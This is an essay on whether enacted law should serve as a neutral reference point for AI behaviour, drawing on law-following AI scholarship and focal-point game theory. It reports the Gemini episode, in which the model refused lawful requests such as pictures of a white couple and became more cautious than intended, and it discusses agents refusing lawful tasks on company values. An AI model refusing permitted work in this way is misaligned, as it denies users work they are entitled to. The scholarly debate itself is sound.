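# Enacted Law as a Neutral Reference Point for AI Behaviour

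## The dispute over whose values AI follows, and the proposal to use law

The companies that build artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decide which requests the systems should refuse and how they should treat subjects on which people disagree. Researchers call the work of making a system behave as intended *alignment*. This work includes the technical task of getting the system to comply and the normative task of deciding what it should comply with.

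Users, developers and governments want different things from the same AI systems, and at present a handful of companies decide for all of them. One proposal is to rely instead on enacted law, meaning the constitutions, statutes and regulations that bodies with public authority make, as courts apply them. Everyone can read this law, it already binds everyone, and legislatures wrote most of it without AI in mind. Lawyers and computer scientists have developed the proposal, mostly since 2022, under the names *law-following AI* and *legal alignment*.

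Tenant screening shows what the parties might disagree about. The US government gives some low-income tenants vouchers that cover part of the rent of a private home. Some states forbid landlords to reject applicants because they would pay with a voucher, and others allow it. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, to screen out all such applicants for a flat. If the agent's developer thinks this is unfair to poor tenants and trains the agent to refuse everywhere, landlords in the permissive states can complain that a software company has taken away a choice their state leaves to them. If the developer thinks landlords should choose their tenants freely and trains the agent to help everywhere, tenants can complain of the opposite bias, and in some states the agent will be helping to break the law. A law-following agent refuses wherever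 the state forbids the screening, but versions of the proposal differ on what it should do where the state allows it.

### How developers set a model's conduct

The developer first writes down how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by seventeen scholars of law, computer science and philosophy, describes how the developer then trains the model to follow these specifications. Human raters or other AI models judge the model's outputs against them, and the developer repeatedly refines the model to bring its outputs closer to them. Some models can also retrieve the specifications and reason about them before answering. *Company values* are the rules of conduct that a developer writes for its own models.

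Law already has a modest place in these documents. OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to Kolt and colleagues, the revised constitution of 2026 no longer draws on such texts but still incorporates legal principles. Other developers bring in law at later stages. Meta's Llama Guard, a filter that checks what a model produces, sorts hazards into categories with a legal basis, and Google forbids unlawful uses in the policy its customers must accept.

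Instructing an AI system to obey the law does not ensure that it will. Kolt and colleagues conclude that developers do not generally design current systems to comply with the law. The available tests mostly measure how well a model performs legal tasks, such as finding a statute or reading a contract. Few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing other work, such as writing an advertisement.

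The values in these documents can also conflict. OpenAI ranks its rules in a "chain of command", which resolves some conflicts but not others. Anthropic gave little guidance on conflicts in its first constitution and tried to correct this in its second. The problem is greatest when the value itself is politically disputed. Kolt and colleagues complain that OpenAI explains its principle "Uphold fairness" only through a few short scenarios. People who disagree about housing vouchers largely disagree about what is fair to the tenant or the landlord, so an instruction to be fair gives an agent no way to choose between their positions. That choice falls to whoever grades the answers in training, and developers have not let the public take part in it, apart from a few experiments in public consultation.

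### The Gemini episode

The best-known dispute over company values arose in February 2024 over pictures generated by Gemini, Google's AI model. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents the episode as a lesson about alignment. Google had tried to make the people in Gemini's pictures more diverse. When users asked for German soldiers of 1943, Gemini depicted them as racially diverse. It also refused to make pictures of a white couple while making them of couples of other races. Google explained within days that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended.

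Many people on the right took the incident as proof that AI products carried the liberal views of their makers. Some concluded that all alignment work was a covert way to push AI leftward. The investor Marc Andreessen had voiced a similar suspicion before the Gemini incident, writing in June 2023 that those who wanted to control AI's output were a very narrow slice of the world's population, and that their opponents saw them as thought police. The suspicion was still current in January 2025, when President Trump declared in an executive order that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

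Critics on the left had complained for years about demographic and ideological bias in the same kind of system. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that Google was trying to correct the sort of bias these critics had warned about. Its attempt led to complaints from the other side.

O'Keefe and colleagues think research has borne out the complaint from the right, since studies consistently find that the political views these systems express are closest to the centre left. The two studies they cite date from 2024 and tested ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about other companies' models or the systems of 2026. Gemini is awkward evidence too. If Google's explanation is true, the company never wanted the results that angered people, and the failure was partly one of control, as O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote. The episode does show how quickly people will read a developer's politics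 into a model's behaviour once they know that the developer has been adjusting it.

### From company values to law

O'Keefe and colleagues, four legal scholars, three of them at the Institute for Law & AI, start from an "intent-aligned" agent, one that does whatever its *principal* (the person it works for) intends. They regard intent-alignment as value-neutral because it concerns only whether the agent obeys. But an agent that only obeys would help a principal commit crimes, making it what they call an AI henchman, so it needs some further constraint. The usual candidate is "value-alignment", which adds ethical limits, normally chosen by the developer. This approach gave rise to the trouble over Gemini. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the constraint come from law instead. The resulting agent, a law-following AI, serves its principal loyally but will not break the law in doing so.

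They give two kinds of reason for preferring law to the developer's ethics. The first is political. They argue that in a republic, law, though imperfect, has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". A US federal statute has to pass two chambers that answer to different electorates, so it is likely to reflect broad agreement, and courts can strike it down if it violates the constitution. They take the point about the two chambers from a dissenting opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch. That point applies well to acts of Congress but poorly to regulations, which agencies write and which make up much of what an AI agent would have to obey in ordinary business.

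Their other reasons are procedural. People broadly agree on where to find the law, but they agree far less on the sources of ethics. Legal rules also tend to be clearer than ethical maxims. Lawyers argue over what the law means, but it is easier to judge whether a legal argument is valid than whether an ethical one is right, and a court can settle an argument that would otherwise continue. For example, a landlord and a tenants' union may never agree on whether it is fair to turn away housing voucher holders, but both can read the state's statute, and a judge can rule on it if the wording is unclear.

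The comparison with ethics goes back to an earlier article by John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) distinguishes fitting an AI to one person's wishes from fitting it to a whole society. Nay would let people choose any ethical framework for their own AI, but he thinks ethics is unsuitable as the main guide for a whole society. He argues that philosophers have no single theory precise enough to build from and no agreed test of whether a machine has applied it correctly. Even if developers all settled on one theory, they could not persuade everyone else to accept it, and they would have no accepted way of revising it as opinions changed. Law has courts to test whether it has been applied correctly and legislatures to revise it. Nay considers an ethical equivalent, a council whose rulings every affected person would respect even when they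 disagreed, and dismisses it as not remotely practical. He also argues that, because companies want to avoid liability, an AI that keeps to the law can compete in the market, while one built to be as moral as possible might lose out.

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) makes the same point about liability and adds that centuries of real disputes have tested the law in a way that no ethical theory can match. He also suggests that users may accept a refusal more readily when it is made on legal grounds. A landlord who is told that state law forbids the screening might complain less than one who is told it is unfair. Boeglin presents this as likely but reports no experiment on refusals.

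He says earlier writers treated law as an umpire that enforces prohibitions, and he wants it to act as a coach as well, so that an AI learns from the law of agency or contract whom it serves and how to read an ambiguous request. *Legal alignment* is this wider programme of using legal rules, methods and concepts to decide how AI systems should act. Kolt and colleagues divide it into three lines of research: the content of legal rules as a standard of conduct, legal interpretation as a way to reason about unclear instructions, and legal institutions as models for relations between people and AI. The dispute over whose values an AI follows mainly concerns the content of the rules.

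The agreement among these authors should not count as four separate endorsements, because O'Keefe and Boeglin both helped write the survey by Kolt and colleagues, and the later works cite the earlier ones. The works also differ in scope. O'Keefe and colleagues argue most strongly for applying their proposal to high-stakes uses, especially in government, and to core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A state housing rule that binds private landlords is near the edge of that proposal. It fits more easily within the one by Kolt and colleagues, whose examples of laws an AI should respect range from copyright to anti-discrimination law.

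### Legitimacy and neutrality

These works mostly argue that law has a stronger claim to govern than a company does, not that law is neutral. When O'Keefe and colleagues compare law with the developer's values, they claim only that law is more legitimate and that disputes about it are easier to resolve. They reserve the word "value-neutral" for obedience to the principal. Kolt and colleagues likewise base their case on the public legitimacy of law and on institutions that, at their best, work in the open and answer to the public. Boeglin comes close to denying that law is neutral, describing lawmaking as the battleground on which people with different ethical commitments fight over whose values will become mandatory for all.

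Nay goes furthest in the other direction. He endorses a remark by the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted democratic citizens' shared idea of justice to depend as little as possible on disputed philosophical or religious doctrines. That is a kind of neutrality about the reasons people give for a rule. But Rawls was stating an aim for a society's basic idea of justice, and a legislature can pass a statute for openly partisan or religious reasons. Nay concedes that law reflects the historical distribution of political power and aggregates people's values imperfectly. Like the others, he mainly argues that no more democratic record of those values exists.

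A law can be legitimate without being neutral. If a state forbids landlords to turn away voucher holders, it has taken the tenants' side. A landlord there may accept that the legislature had every right to pass the rule and still deny that it is neutral. A defender of the proposal who claims only legitimacy can agree with him, but one who has promised neutrality must answer his objection. This kind of legitimacy also applies only in democracies, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge when they confine the claim to republics. Boeglin limits it in the same way. He lists democratic failings in the United States too: gerrymandered districts, presidents who lose the national vote, and an unelected Supreme Court, though he thinks every rival standard has worse failings.

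### The argument in five steps

None of the four works sets out the argument from neutral ground in full. The version below combines their claims and adds the missing steps.

1. Users, developers and governments disagree about how AI systems should behave, and all of them lose if they have no common standard.
2. If one of them chooses the standard, the others will dispute it.
3. Law is public, it binds all of them, and none of them chose it for AI.
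4. So law is less open to dispute than company values are. The people it applies to are less likely to reject it.
5. So law should be the reference point where the parties disagree.

The disagreement in step 1 is plain enough, but it is less plain that everyone loses without a common standard. If people could choose among AI systems with different values, as they choose among newspapers, each might be content with their own. O'Keefe and colleagues even count it as a merit of their proposal that developers and users could build agents with more varied values. A common standard is necessary because AI systems affect third parties. The voucher holder, for example, did not choose the landlord's agent and cannot switch to another. Nay builds his case for public law on effects of this kind and describes law as a "coordinating focal point of values". A focal point is an outcome that people converge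 on because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it.

Gemini supports step 2, with the reservations already given. O'Keefe and colleagues think the reaction is natural, because competing factions in a pluralistic society will object to any system that reflects only one faction's values.

Step 3 combines claims of unequal strength. Law is certainly public, and it binds the parties, at least within its own territory. The appeal to neutral ground depends on the final clause, but these works support that clause least, since they are more concerned with how a legislature made a rule than with what it had in mind. Governments also make law and are themselves parties to the dispute. The clause holds for a housing statute that a state passed before anyone had thought of AI agents, but not for California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or New York's RAISE Act,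 which legislators wrote with AI developers in mind.

The move from there to step 4 assumes that people object to a standard mainly because of who chose it. Sometimes they do, and the anger over Gemini was partly anger at Google's employees. But people also object to what a rule requires, regardless of how it was made. A landlord who loses under the voucher statute may not care how old it is. Boeglin's conjecture about refusals is directly relevant to this step.

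### Law as minimum and law as sole limit

Step 5 can mean two things. It can mean that law is a *minimum*, so an AI must do nothing unlawful but its developer may add further limits. It can also mean that law is the *sole limit*, so an AI should refuse nothing lawful and company values add no limits. Under both readings, the agent refuses to screen for vouchers where a state forbids it. Where a state allows it, a developer who thinks the practice unfair may still train the agent to refuse if law is a minimum, but the agent has to help if law is the sole limit.

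The dispute that prompted the argument is almost entirely about the second situation. O'Keefe and colleagues locate the controversy over value-alignment in cases where a model overrides its users' *lawful* requests, such as a request for a picture of a white couple. Google could have released the same Gemini, with the same refusals, while treating law as a minimum. That minimum would stop a developer from building an agent that helps with unlawful screening, but it would not help the landlord in the permissive state, or anyone else who objects that a company's values prevent them from doing something the law allows. Law would displace company values only if it were the sole limit on what a model may do.

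The writers who have done most to develop the proposal do not argue that law should be the only limit on AI behaviour. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" meant to complement other approaches, not replace them. O'Keefe and colleagues want law to be the main focus of research once obedience is not enough, but they deny that it should be the only constraint or that AI agents should do no moral reasoning of their own. Nay would make law the core and ethics a secondary effort. Boeglin calls legal alignment fully compatible with ethical commitments beyond the law. He disagrees with the legal scholar Bryan Casey, who comes closest to treating law as the only limit when he predicts that robots "will not maximize morality, but minimize liability". Even Casey is only describing what he expects profit-seeking firms to do, without claiming that they ought to do it.

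They have reasons not to make law the only limit on AI behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so. A state can leave an act unpunished without requiring every tool to assist with it. For example, developers train their models to be honest, although many lies are lawful. If law were the only limit, a model would have to tell any lawful lie its user requested. In a harder case from Boeglin, US criminal law forbids producing sexualized images of anyone under eighteen but does not settle whether it is ethical to produce them of someone who has just turned eighteen. With law as the only limit, a developer could not tell its model to decline the second kind of request.

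Boeglin considers what an AI might do when the law doesn't settle a question. It could look for the purpose behind the rule, which in the case of the images would lead it to refuse what the wording of the law permits. It could fall back on an ethical theory, but someone would have to choose the theory. Or it could leave the decision to a human principal. This last option keeps the developer's values out if the principal is the user: the landlord in the permissive state decides for himself, and law is in effect the only limit on his agent. But Boeglin allows that the principal might instead be the developer or the firm that deploys the system, in which case a company's values would decide the questions that the law leaves open.

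As a compromise, developers could keep a short list of limits that hardly anyone disputes, such as honesty, and otherwise let the law decide. O'Keefe and colleagues lean this way when they describe honesty as uncontroversial and predict that law-following would solve most of the problems that value-alignment is meant to solve. This would leave much less to argue about, but the developer would still write the list, and by the reasoning of step 2 the other parties could dispute its contents.

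## Focal points: how a public rule can bring opponents together

The argument from neutral ground begins with the claim that users, developers and governments all lose if they have no common standard. If so, they need a way to choose one when each prefers a different standard. Nay's description of law as a "focal point" of values suggests a way. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the legal scholar Richard McAdams later applied it to law. Their work explains why people might follow a rule they dislike, even when nobody will punish them for ignoring it.

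### Schelling's meeting problem

Schelling started with people who want to match each other's choices but cannot talk. Suppose two shoppers lose each other in a department store and want to meet, but don't care where. Each has to predict where the other will go, but the other's choice depends on the same kind of prediction, so neither can reason their way to an answer.

People nevertheless do much better than chance. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) recounts the informal experiments in which Schelling showed this. He asked residents of New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York City if they had arranged nothing in advance. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. When he asked people to try to name the same positive number as a partner, 40% chose 1. Grand Central is not a more logical choice than the Empire State Building,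 but it stood out to people from New Haven, and each of them could guess that it stood out to the others.

People also adjust their answers deliberately. Judith Mehta and colleagues asked 88 people to name any flower they liked, and 35% said "rose". Another 90 people stood to earn more if they named the same flower as an anonymous partner, and 67% said "rose". Many of the second group probably thought of another flower first and switched because they expected others to say "rose".

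A third party can also supply the focal point. Schelling imagined a sign in the department store suggesting that separated shoppers meet at the information booth. They would probably go there even if they had a low opinion of the store's management, because they would have no other sign to follow. John Van Huyck and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players had to choose the same one of three equally good options. When the experimenters recommended one, the match rate rose from 40% to 98%.

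### Law as the third party

McAdams argues that law can work like the sign in the store. Economists usually explain obedience to law by the fear of penalties, and other social scientists often explain it by legitimacy, the belief that the lawmaker deserves to be obeyed. McAdams accepts both explanations and adds that law can also change behaviour just by changing what people expect of each other. Suppose the government of a country with no traffic customs announces that everyone should drive on the left, and everyone knows it will never punish anyone for driving on the right. Drivers will still tend to keep left, because each now expects the others to do so and wants to avoid a collision.

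For several hundred years, medieval Iceland had courts but no police or sheriffs to carry out their judgments. The winner had to enforce a judgment with the help of his relatives, yet judgments still had some effect. McAdams suggests that a ruling led each side to expect the winner to fight for his claim, which gave the loser a reason to back down. Iceland is therefore an example of law working without state penalties, though still with the threat of private violence.

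Anyone can make an announcement, but McAdams thinks law often has an advantage because it tends to get publicity. A message creates a focal point only if people know about it and have reason to think others do too. Newspapers report on new statutes, governments post signs, and people have an incentive to learn about rules that carry penalties. Law can also stand out. If traders must choose among three systems of measurement that each have many supporters, one more endorsement will make no difference unless it comes from an unusual source. A state whose officials all endorse the same system may be such a source. Finally, if people see that others usually do what officials announce, the officials gain a reputation for predicting behaviour, and people will pay more attention to their next announcement.

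McAdams qualifies each of these advantages. The public is often ignorant or misinformed about what the law requires. If several local governments endorse different systems of measurement and one religious leader endorses another, the religious leader's choice may stand out most. Law also has difficulty replacing an established custom. If everyone drives on the right, an unenforced order to drive on the left will probably fail, because each driver will expect the others to keep driving on the right.

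In *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's 2015 book on the subject, Gulati gives an example from his home town in India, where most drivers treat a stop sign as only a suggestion. Everyone can see the sign, but Gulati thinks a driver who came to a full stop would probably cause an accident, because no one else would expect it.

### A game between a firm and a user

The parties to a dispute about AI strongly prefer different rules, but all do badly if they fail to agree on one. Schelling called this kind of situation a *mixed-motive game*. It differs from choosing a side of the road to drive on, where drivers do not mind which side they use as long as everyone uses the same one.

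Suppose an AI developer (the firm) wants its model to follow a strict norm for some kind of request, and a business customer (the user) wants a lenient one. The firm has to train the model and the user has to plan its work around the model before either knows what the other has done. If both act on the same norm, both benefit, but the one who prefers that norm benefits more. If they act on different norms, the product is useless to the user and the firm earns nothing from it. The table gives the firm's payoff first and the user's second.

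| | User acts on strict | User acts on lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm acts on strict** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm acts on lenient** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If both act on strict, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both act on lenient, so both outcomes are equilibria. Nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other, so the parties may end up guessing. There is also a "mixed" equilibrium, in which each chooses at random, with odds that make the other's two choices equally good. If the user acts on strict with probability *q*, the firm expects 3*q* from acting on strict and 1 − *q* from acting on lenient, which are equal when *q* is 1/4. By the same reasoning, the firm acts on strict with probability 3/4.

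The probability that both act on strict is therefore 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16, and the probability that both act on lenient is the same. They match only 3/8 of the time. Each party's expected payoff is 3 × 3/16 + 1 × 3/16, or 0.75.

Now suppose the legislature enacts the strict norm, with no penalty for ignoring it, and both parties know this. Each party does best by following the strict norm if it expects the other to follow it. The firm then gets 3 and the user gets 1. The user would have preferred the lenient norm but is still better off than when it was guessing. If the legislature had enacted the lenient norm, the same would have been true of the firm, which would have preferred the strict one.

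But the party whose norm becomes law gains 2.25 compared with guessing, while the other gains only 0.25. Both therefore have good reason to lobby over which norm the legislature enacts, even though both prefer either norm to none. If each norm is equally likely to become law, each party has an expected payoff of 2 before the legislature chooses. McAdams reports a similar calculation for a sharper conflict, in which the payoffs for matching are 5 and 1. Two people who guess match only 28% of the time and expect 0.83 each, but they would expect 3 each if they followed a mediator's coin flip.

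### When the signal makes no difference

The result depends on what the parties could get elsewhere. Suppose the user can get 1.5 from another company's model. If the legislature enacts the strict norm, the user will leave rather than accept 1, so the law keeps the user and the firm together only if it favours the user. If the alternative is worth 0.9 instead, the user would leave without a law, since guessing is worth only 0.75. With a law, the user would stay even under the strict norm, which is still worth 1. The law is most useful to people whose alternatives are better than guessing but worse than following the norm they like less.

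Schelling had a similar limit in mind when he discussed the white line down the middle of a road. A road authority can paint the line well off centre and drivers on the narrow side will still respect it, because they want to avoid a crash. But as McAdams points out, they will ignore a line that leaves too little room for a car.

The signal also makes no difference if one party can move first. Suppose the firm releases its model, and the user sees how it behaves before planning any work around it. If the model is strict, the user gets 1 by adapting to it and 0 by acting as if it were lenient. The firm can foresee this, so it trains a strict model and gets 3. Neither party has to guess what the other will do, so they don't need a focal point.

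A law without penalties cannot help the user in this situation. If the legislature announces that the norm should be lenient, the firm can still release a strict model, and the user will still do better by adapting. To change the firm's choice, the legislature would have to impose a penalty greater than 2, the difference between the firm's payoffs under the two norms.

This version of the game resembles the way developers release AI models, since most users learn how a model behaves by using it. A developer can retrain the model if enough people complain, so its first move need not be final. The two sides may then enter a longer contest in which each waits for the other to give in. A public rule could influence that contest by indicating which side is more likely to yield.

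### What the experiments found

McAdams uses a game called Hawk/Dove to describe such contests. Each party can insist or yield. Each would most like to insist while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Two neighbours who both claim a strip of land are in this position if each would rather give it up than fight over it.

In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) recruited 103 undergraduates for a version of this game. Eight served as leaders, and the rest played about nine rounds for real money, never facing the same anonymous opponent twice. If one player insisted and the other yielded, the one who insisted gained $2 and the other gained nothing. If both yielded, each gained $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1.

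The researchers varied the message that players received before each round. Some players received no message. Others watched the experimenter spin a pointer, which landed on one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other yields. In a third condition, a student chosen by lottery wrote a recommendation on the blackboard. In the fourth, the student earned this role by scoring well on a quiz about a recent election. The researchers told everyone that they were free to ignore the message. They also secretly told the chosen students what to recommend, so that their messages matched those from the spinner.

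| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Random spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The figure for players who received no message is the share of choices that happened to match what the message would have recommended. The spinner raised this figure by 14 percentage points, even though it had no authority, could not punish anyone, and everyone could see that it worked by chance. The leader chosen by quiz had a significantly larger effect than the spinner. The leader chosen by lottery had almost the same effect as the leader chosen by quiz, but the difference between the lottery leader and the spinner was not statistically significant.

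The players also came to think it fair to follow the message. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of opponents' choices at 5.30 on average when the opponent followed it and 4.54 when the opponent did not. They particularly disliked opponents who insisted when the message was to yield. McAdams and Nadler suggest that players realised they would all earn more on average if everyone followed the spinner. People might similarly regard some laws as fair because the laws help them avoid damaging fights. This is speculation, since players were not asked why they gave these ratings.

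The first experiment never mentioned law, but *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) reports two new experiments that did. In the first of these, 361 adults imagined that a cat they had adopted as a kitten had been stolen and sold to a person called Morgan, who did not know it was stolen. The participant and Morgan had to decide at the same moment whether to insist on keeping the cat or give in. Some participants read that no court had ever settled who owned a cat in such a case. Others read that under an old court decision the cat belonged to Morgan. Everyone knew that a lawsuit would cost too much and that neither the police nor the courts would act.

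The researchers also varied what would happen if both people insisted. In one version, the cat would go to a distant shelter and might die there, which was the worst outcome for both people. Without the law, 44% of participants insisted, compared with 27% with it. In the other, the cat would go to a responsible owner far away, and insisting was the better choice whatever Morgan did. The law had almost no effect there, as 66% insisted without it and 64% with it. Respect for the law could have influenced people in both versions, but a focal point could work only where they needed to coordinate.

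These results fit the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. When the researchers tested directly whether the law had a larger effect in the first version than in the second, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), which they attribute to a lack of statistical power. In a pilot study, about a fifth of the people who read the second version ranked the outcomes as if they did need to coordinate, which may have made the difference harder to detect.

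The second experiment gave clearer results. Ninety-two law students imagined negotiating a contract in which the only open question was what each party would owe for breaking it. The two sides preferred different remedies and had to submit their final choices at the same time. If the choices differed, there would be no contract. Some students read that the law supplied the other side's preferred remedy as a default, which the parties could replace. When both sides would rather accept the other's remedy than have no contract, the default reduced the share who insisted on their own remedy from 72% to 42%. When both would rather have no contract, the share fell from 90% to 78%, which was not statistically significant. This time the difference between the two situations was significant. The second situation is much like that of the user with a better model elsewhere, because people who preferred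 no contract had little reason to follow the legal default.

In all these experiments, the parties chose at the same time. McAdams and Nadler leave the "messier but more common" case, in which one side acts first, for future research. Their results therefore provide no evidence that a legal signal would influence a developer that has already trained its model.

The cat experiment also gives a reason to doubt that law will settle disputes about values. The law had virtually no effect on the 97 participants who said they had made the choice they thought was deserved, even when the cat might die if both sides insisted. It had more effect on those who said they had calculated the best outcome or done what was best for the cat. People who complain that an AI system is biased usually think it treats someone unfairly, so they may behave more like the first group. But the researchers did not assign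 people to these groups, and some participants may have chosen first and found a reason afterwards.

A focal point may also be weaker if an obviously fairer outcome is available. McAdams describes another game run by Van Huyck and colleagues in which two players could match on payoffs of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When the experimenters recommended one of the unequal outcomes every time, more than half of the players chose the equal split instead. When they alternated between the unequal outcomes, so that the two sides took turns getting more, all the players eventually followed the advice. In the voucher dispute, some people might see a warning to the landlord as a fair compromise between refusing to screen applicants and screening them without comment. If so, the warning would compete with the legal rule as a way to settle the dispute.

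Schelling got a different result with an imagined dispute over $16 that one person had lost and another had found. The two had to agree on a division or get nothing. When a mediator proposed $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, all his subjects accepted, even though they could have chosen an equal split. Perhaps an unequal split seemed more reasonable because the money had belonged to one of them. People may more readily accept a recommendation that favours one side when they can see a reason for it.

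### Which disputes over AI fit the game

McAdams and Nadler test whether a dispute contains an element of coordination by asking whether both sides regard the same outcome as the worst. If they do, a public rule may help them avoid it. If one side would rather have that outcome than give in, the rule needs some other source of influence.

A developer and an individual user often fail this test, because a user who dislikes the model's rules may prefer to stop using it, and the developer usually moves first. A developer and a large customer negotiating a contract are closer to the game, since they might disagree about what the model should do for the customer's employees but both want to complete the deal. A legal default could influence them as it influenced the students in the contract experiment.

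The focal-point idea may fit two competing developers better, depending on what they disagree about. Suppose both want to limit a harmful use of their models, but each could win customers by dropping its own limits. If they faced this choice only once, each would do better by dropping the limits, whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A public announcement would not help, because the developers would still have an incentive to drop the limits even though they knew what to expect of each other. They would need penalties to remove that incentive.

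If two developers compete for many years, each can respond to the other's lapses by dropping its own limits, so both may have reason to keep them. They still have to agree on what the limits are. McAdams and Nadler give the example of residents who want to stop overfishing in a bay. The residents could restrict the number of licences, the catch per person or the number of fishing days. They may disagree about which is best and still prefer any of them to an empty bay. The developers could similarly prefer different rules about which uses to refuse, and an existing statute would give them a single definition for judging each other's conduct. This is the strongest case for law as a focal point in AI, but it applies only if the developers already want some limits.

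The focal-point account fits the relation between a developer and a government less well. A government that enacts a rule about AI is a party to the dispute, not an outsider recommending a solution. It can also enforce the rule, and the developer may comply only to avoid the penalty. Coordination matters more if both sides most want to avoid a long lawsuit. An older statute or an earlier court ruling might then help each side predict which of them will back down.

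The same test applies to the people whom AI systems affect. A landlord and a tenant with a housing voucher may both regard a lawsuit as the worst outcome. If the state forbids landlords to reject voucher holders, the tenant has more reason to insist and the landlord has more reason to give in. But McAdams and Nadler warn that people sometimes give up their legal rights because they cannot afford to sue. If landlords in the area have always turned away voucher holders, tenants may still expect them to do so after the law changes. A law-following agent that refused to screen out these tenants would spare them the confrontation, but only because its developer had trained it to obey the law, not because the law had acted as a focal point.

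### Why a company's rules could also be focal

Focal point theory explains why a common rule is useful, but it does not imply that the rule must come from law. McAdams says that anyone who owned a road could create a focal point by painting a line down it. In the experiments, a random spinner was enough to change people's choices. McAdams and Nadler "make no special claim for law", since social movements and other private actors can also create focal points.

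A company's rules could therefore also serve as a focal point. Suppose one developer's published rules about political images become widely known, and other developers and their customers come to expect them. They may then find it easier to adopt those rules than to argue for different ones, even if they distrust the company or think its rules favour its own interests.

Law has some advantages over company documents. OpenAI and Anthropic publish different rules, so neither document stands out as the only candidate. A statute stands out more within the territory it covers, although less so when users and developers live under several legal systems. McAdams and Nadler also point out that a rule must be clear enough for most people to interpret it the same way. A ban on rejecting voucher holders is clearer than an instruction to "uphold fairness".

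Law compares less well on publicity. Anyone can test a model by asking it to do something, and its developer can tell all its users about a rule at once. Many of those users may not know that their state has a law about housing vouchers. An AI agent might find the statute in seconds, but the statute will not coordinate the landlord and the tenant unless both know about it and each expects the other to act on it.

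People can also converge on a bad rule. Gulati raises this problem for products that become more valuable as more people use them. If a government endorses an inferior product, people may adopt it because they expect others to, and it may then be hard to replace. The same could happen with AI rules. In the game between the firm and the user, suppose the legislature picked a third norm that gave each party only 0.8 when both acted on it, and nothing if only one did. Both would be better off under either of the original norms, but neither could gain by abandoning the third norm alone, so they might keep following it. A dominant company's rules could persist in the same way.

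Prominence alone would favour whichever rule people are most likely to notice and expect others to follow. Anyone who wants law to provide the common rule therefore needs a further reason to prefer it to a company's rules.

### Wax's objection about unequal players

The legal scholar Amy Wax accepts McAdams's basic account of how law changes expectations but questions what law can do for people in unequal positions. In *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, Wax (2000) observes that most of McAdams's examples involve people who can change places. A driver who has to wait at a crossroads today may have priority tomorrow. But if a convention assigns roles by race or sex, the same people will always have to give way.

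The disadvantaged players may also have more to lose from a conflict. Wax illustrates this with a version of Hawk/Dove in which a player who insists while the other yields gets 15 if stronger and 12 if weaker. If both insist, the stronger player loses 2 and the weaker player loses 10. The table shows each player's average payoff when the opponent is equally likely to insist or yield.

| | Average from insisting | Average from yielding |
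|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Weaker player | 1 | 6.5 |

The stronger player will tend to insist and the weaker player to yield, so a convention that favours the stronger group can develop without any help from law. Wax thinks that race and sex often become the basis of such conventions because people notice these traits easily. Law may reinforce a convention by drawing attention to the same traits, but she is mainly concerned that an existing convention will be hard to change through law. A member of the weaker group who starts to insist risks a harmful conflict, and a law without penalties does nothing to make that conflict less harmful.

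According to Wax, McAdams relies on "cranks" to explain how such conventions change, meaning people who lose little from a conflict and are therefore willing to challenge the usual practice. She instead emphasises members of the disadvantaged group who are so outraged by the convention that they accept heavy losses to resist it. Law can encourage them, but their moral feelings drive the change. She accepts that law has an expressive role but denies that it can achieve much simply by changing what self-interested people expect.

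McAdams had already acknowledged in his original article that established conventions limit the power of law. In their later work, which does not discuss Wax, McAdams and Nadler add that a new law may fail because people still expect each other to follow the old practice. They suggest that when such a law succeeds, the social movement that campaigned for it may have persuaded people to assert their new rights. This is close to Wax's explanation of how oppressive norms change, but there is still a danger that a focal rule will reinforce an unequal convention.

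Wax's objection applies to AI developers and users because they cannot easily switch roles. Hardly any user will ever train a leading AI model. A large developer may lose little if one customer leaves, but a small business that has built its work around the model may lose a lot. By Wax's reasoning, the developer's preferred rules could become the convention before any legislature acts. A statute that confirmed those rules would be easy to follow, but it would make the users' disadvantage harder to undo. If the legislature tried to help users instead, its statute would have to overcome what everyone already expected, and would probably fail without penalties.

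## What "neutral" means, and whether anyone chose law for AI

One possible reason to prefer law to a company's rules is that law is neutral between people who disagree about AI. On the argument from neutral ground, law is neutral because none of them chose it for AI. But people who call a rule neutral often mean something else, such as that it favours nobody.

### Senses of neutrality

Philosophers have mostly debated neutrality as a duty of the state. Many liberals think a government should not favour one "conception of the good" (a view of what makes a life worthwhile, such as a religion). Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), defends a version of this view and distinguishes several meanings of neutrality. A state violates *neutrality of aim* if it adopts a policy to make one conception more or less successful. It violates *neutrality of justification* if its fundamental reason for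 the policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception. It violates *neutrality of effects* if the policy makes one conception more successful than its rivals, relative to a suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference.

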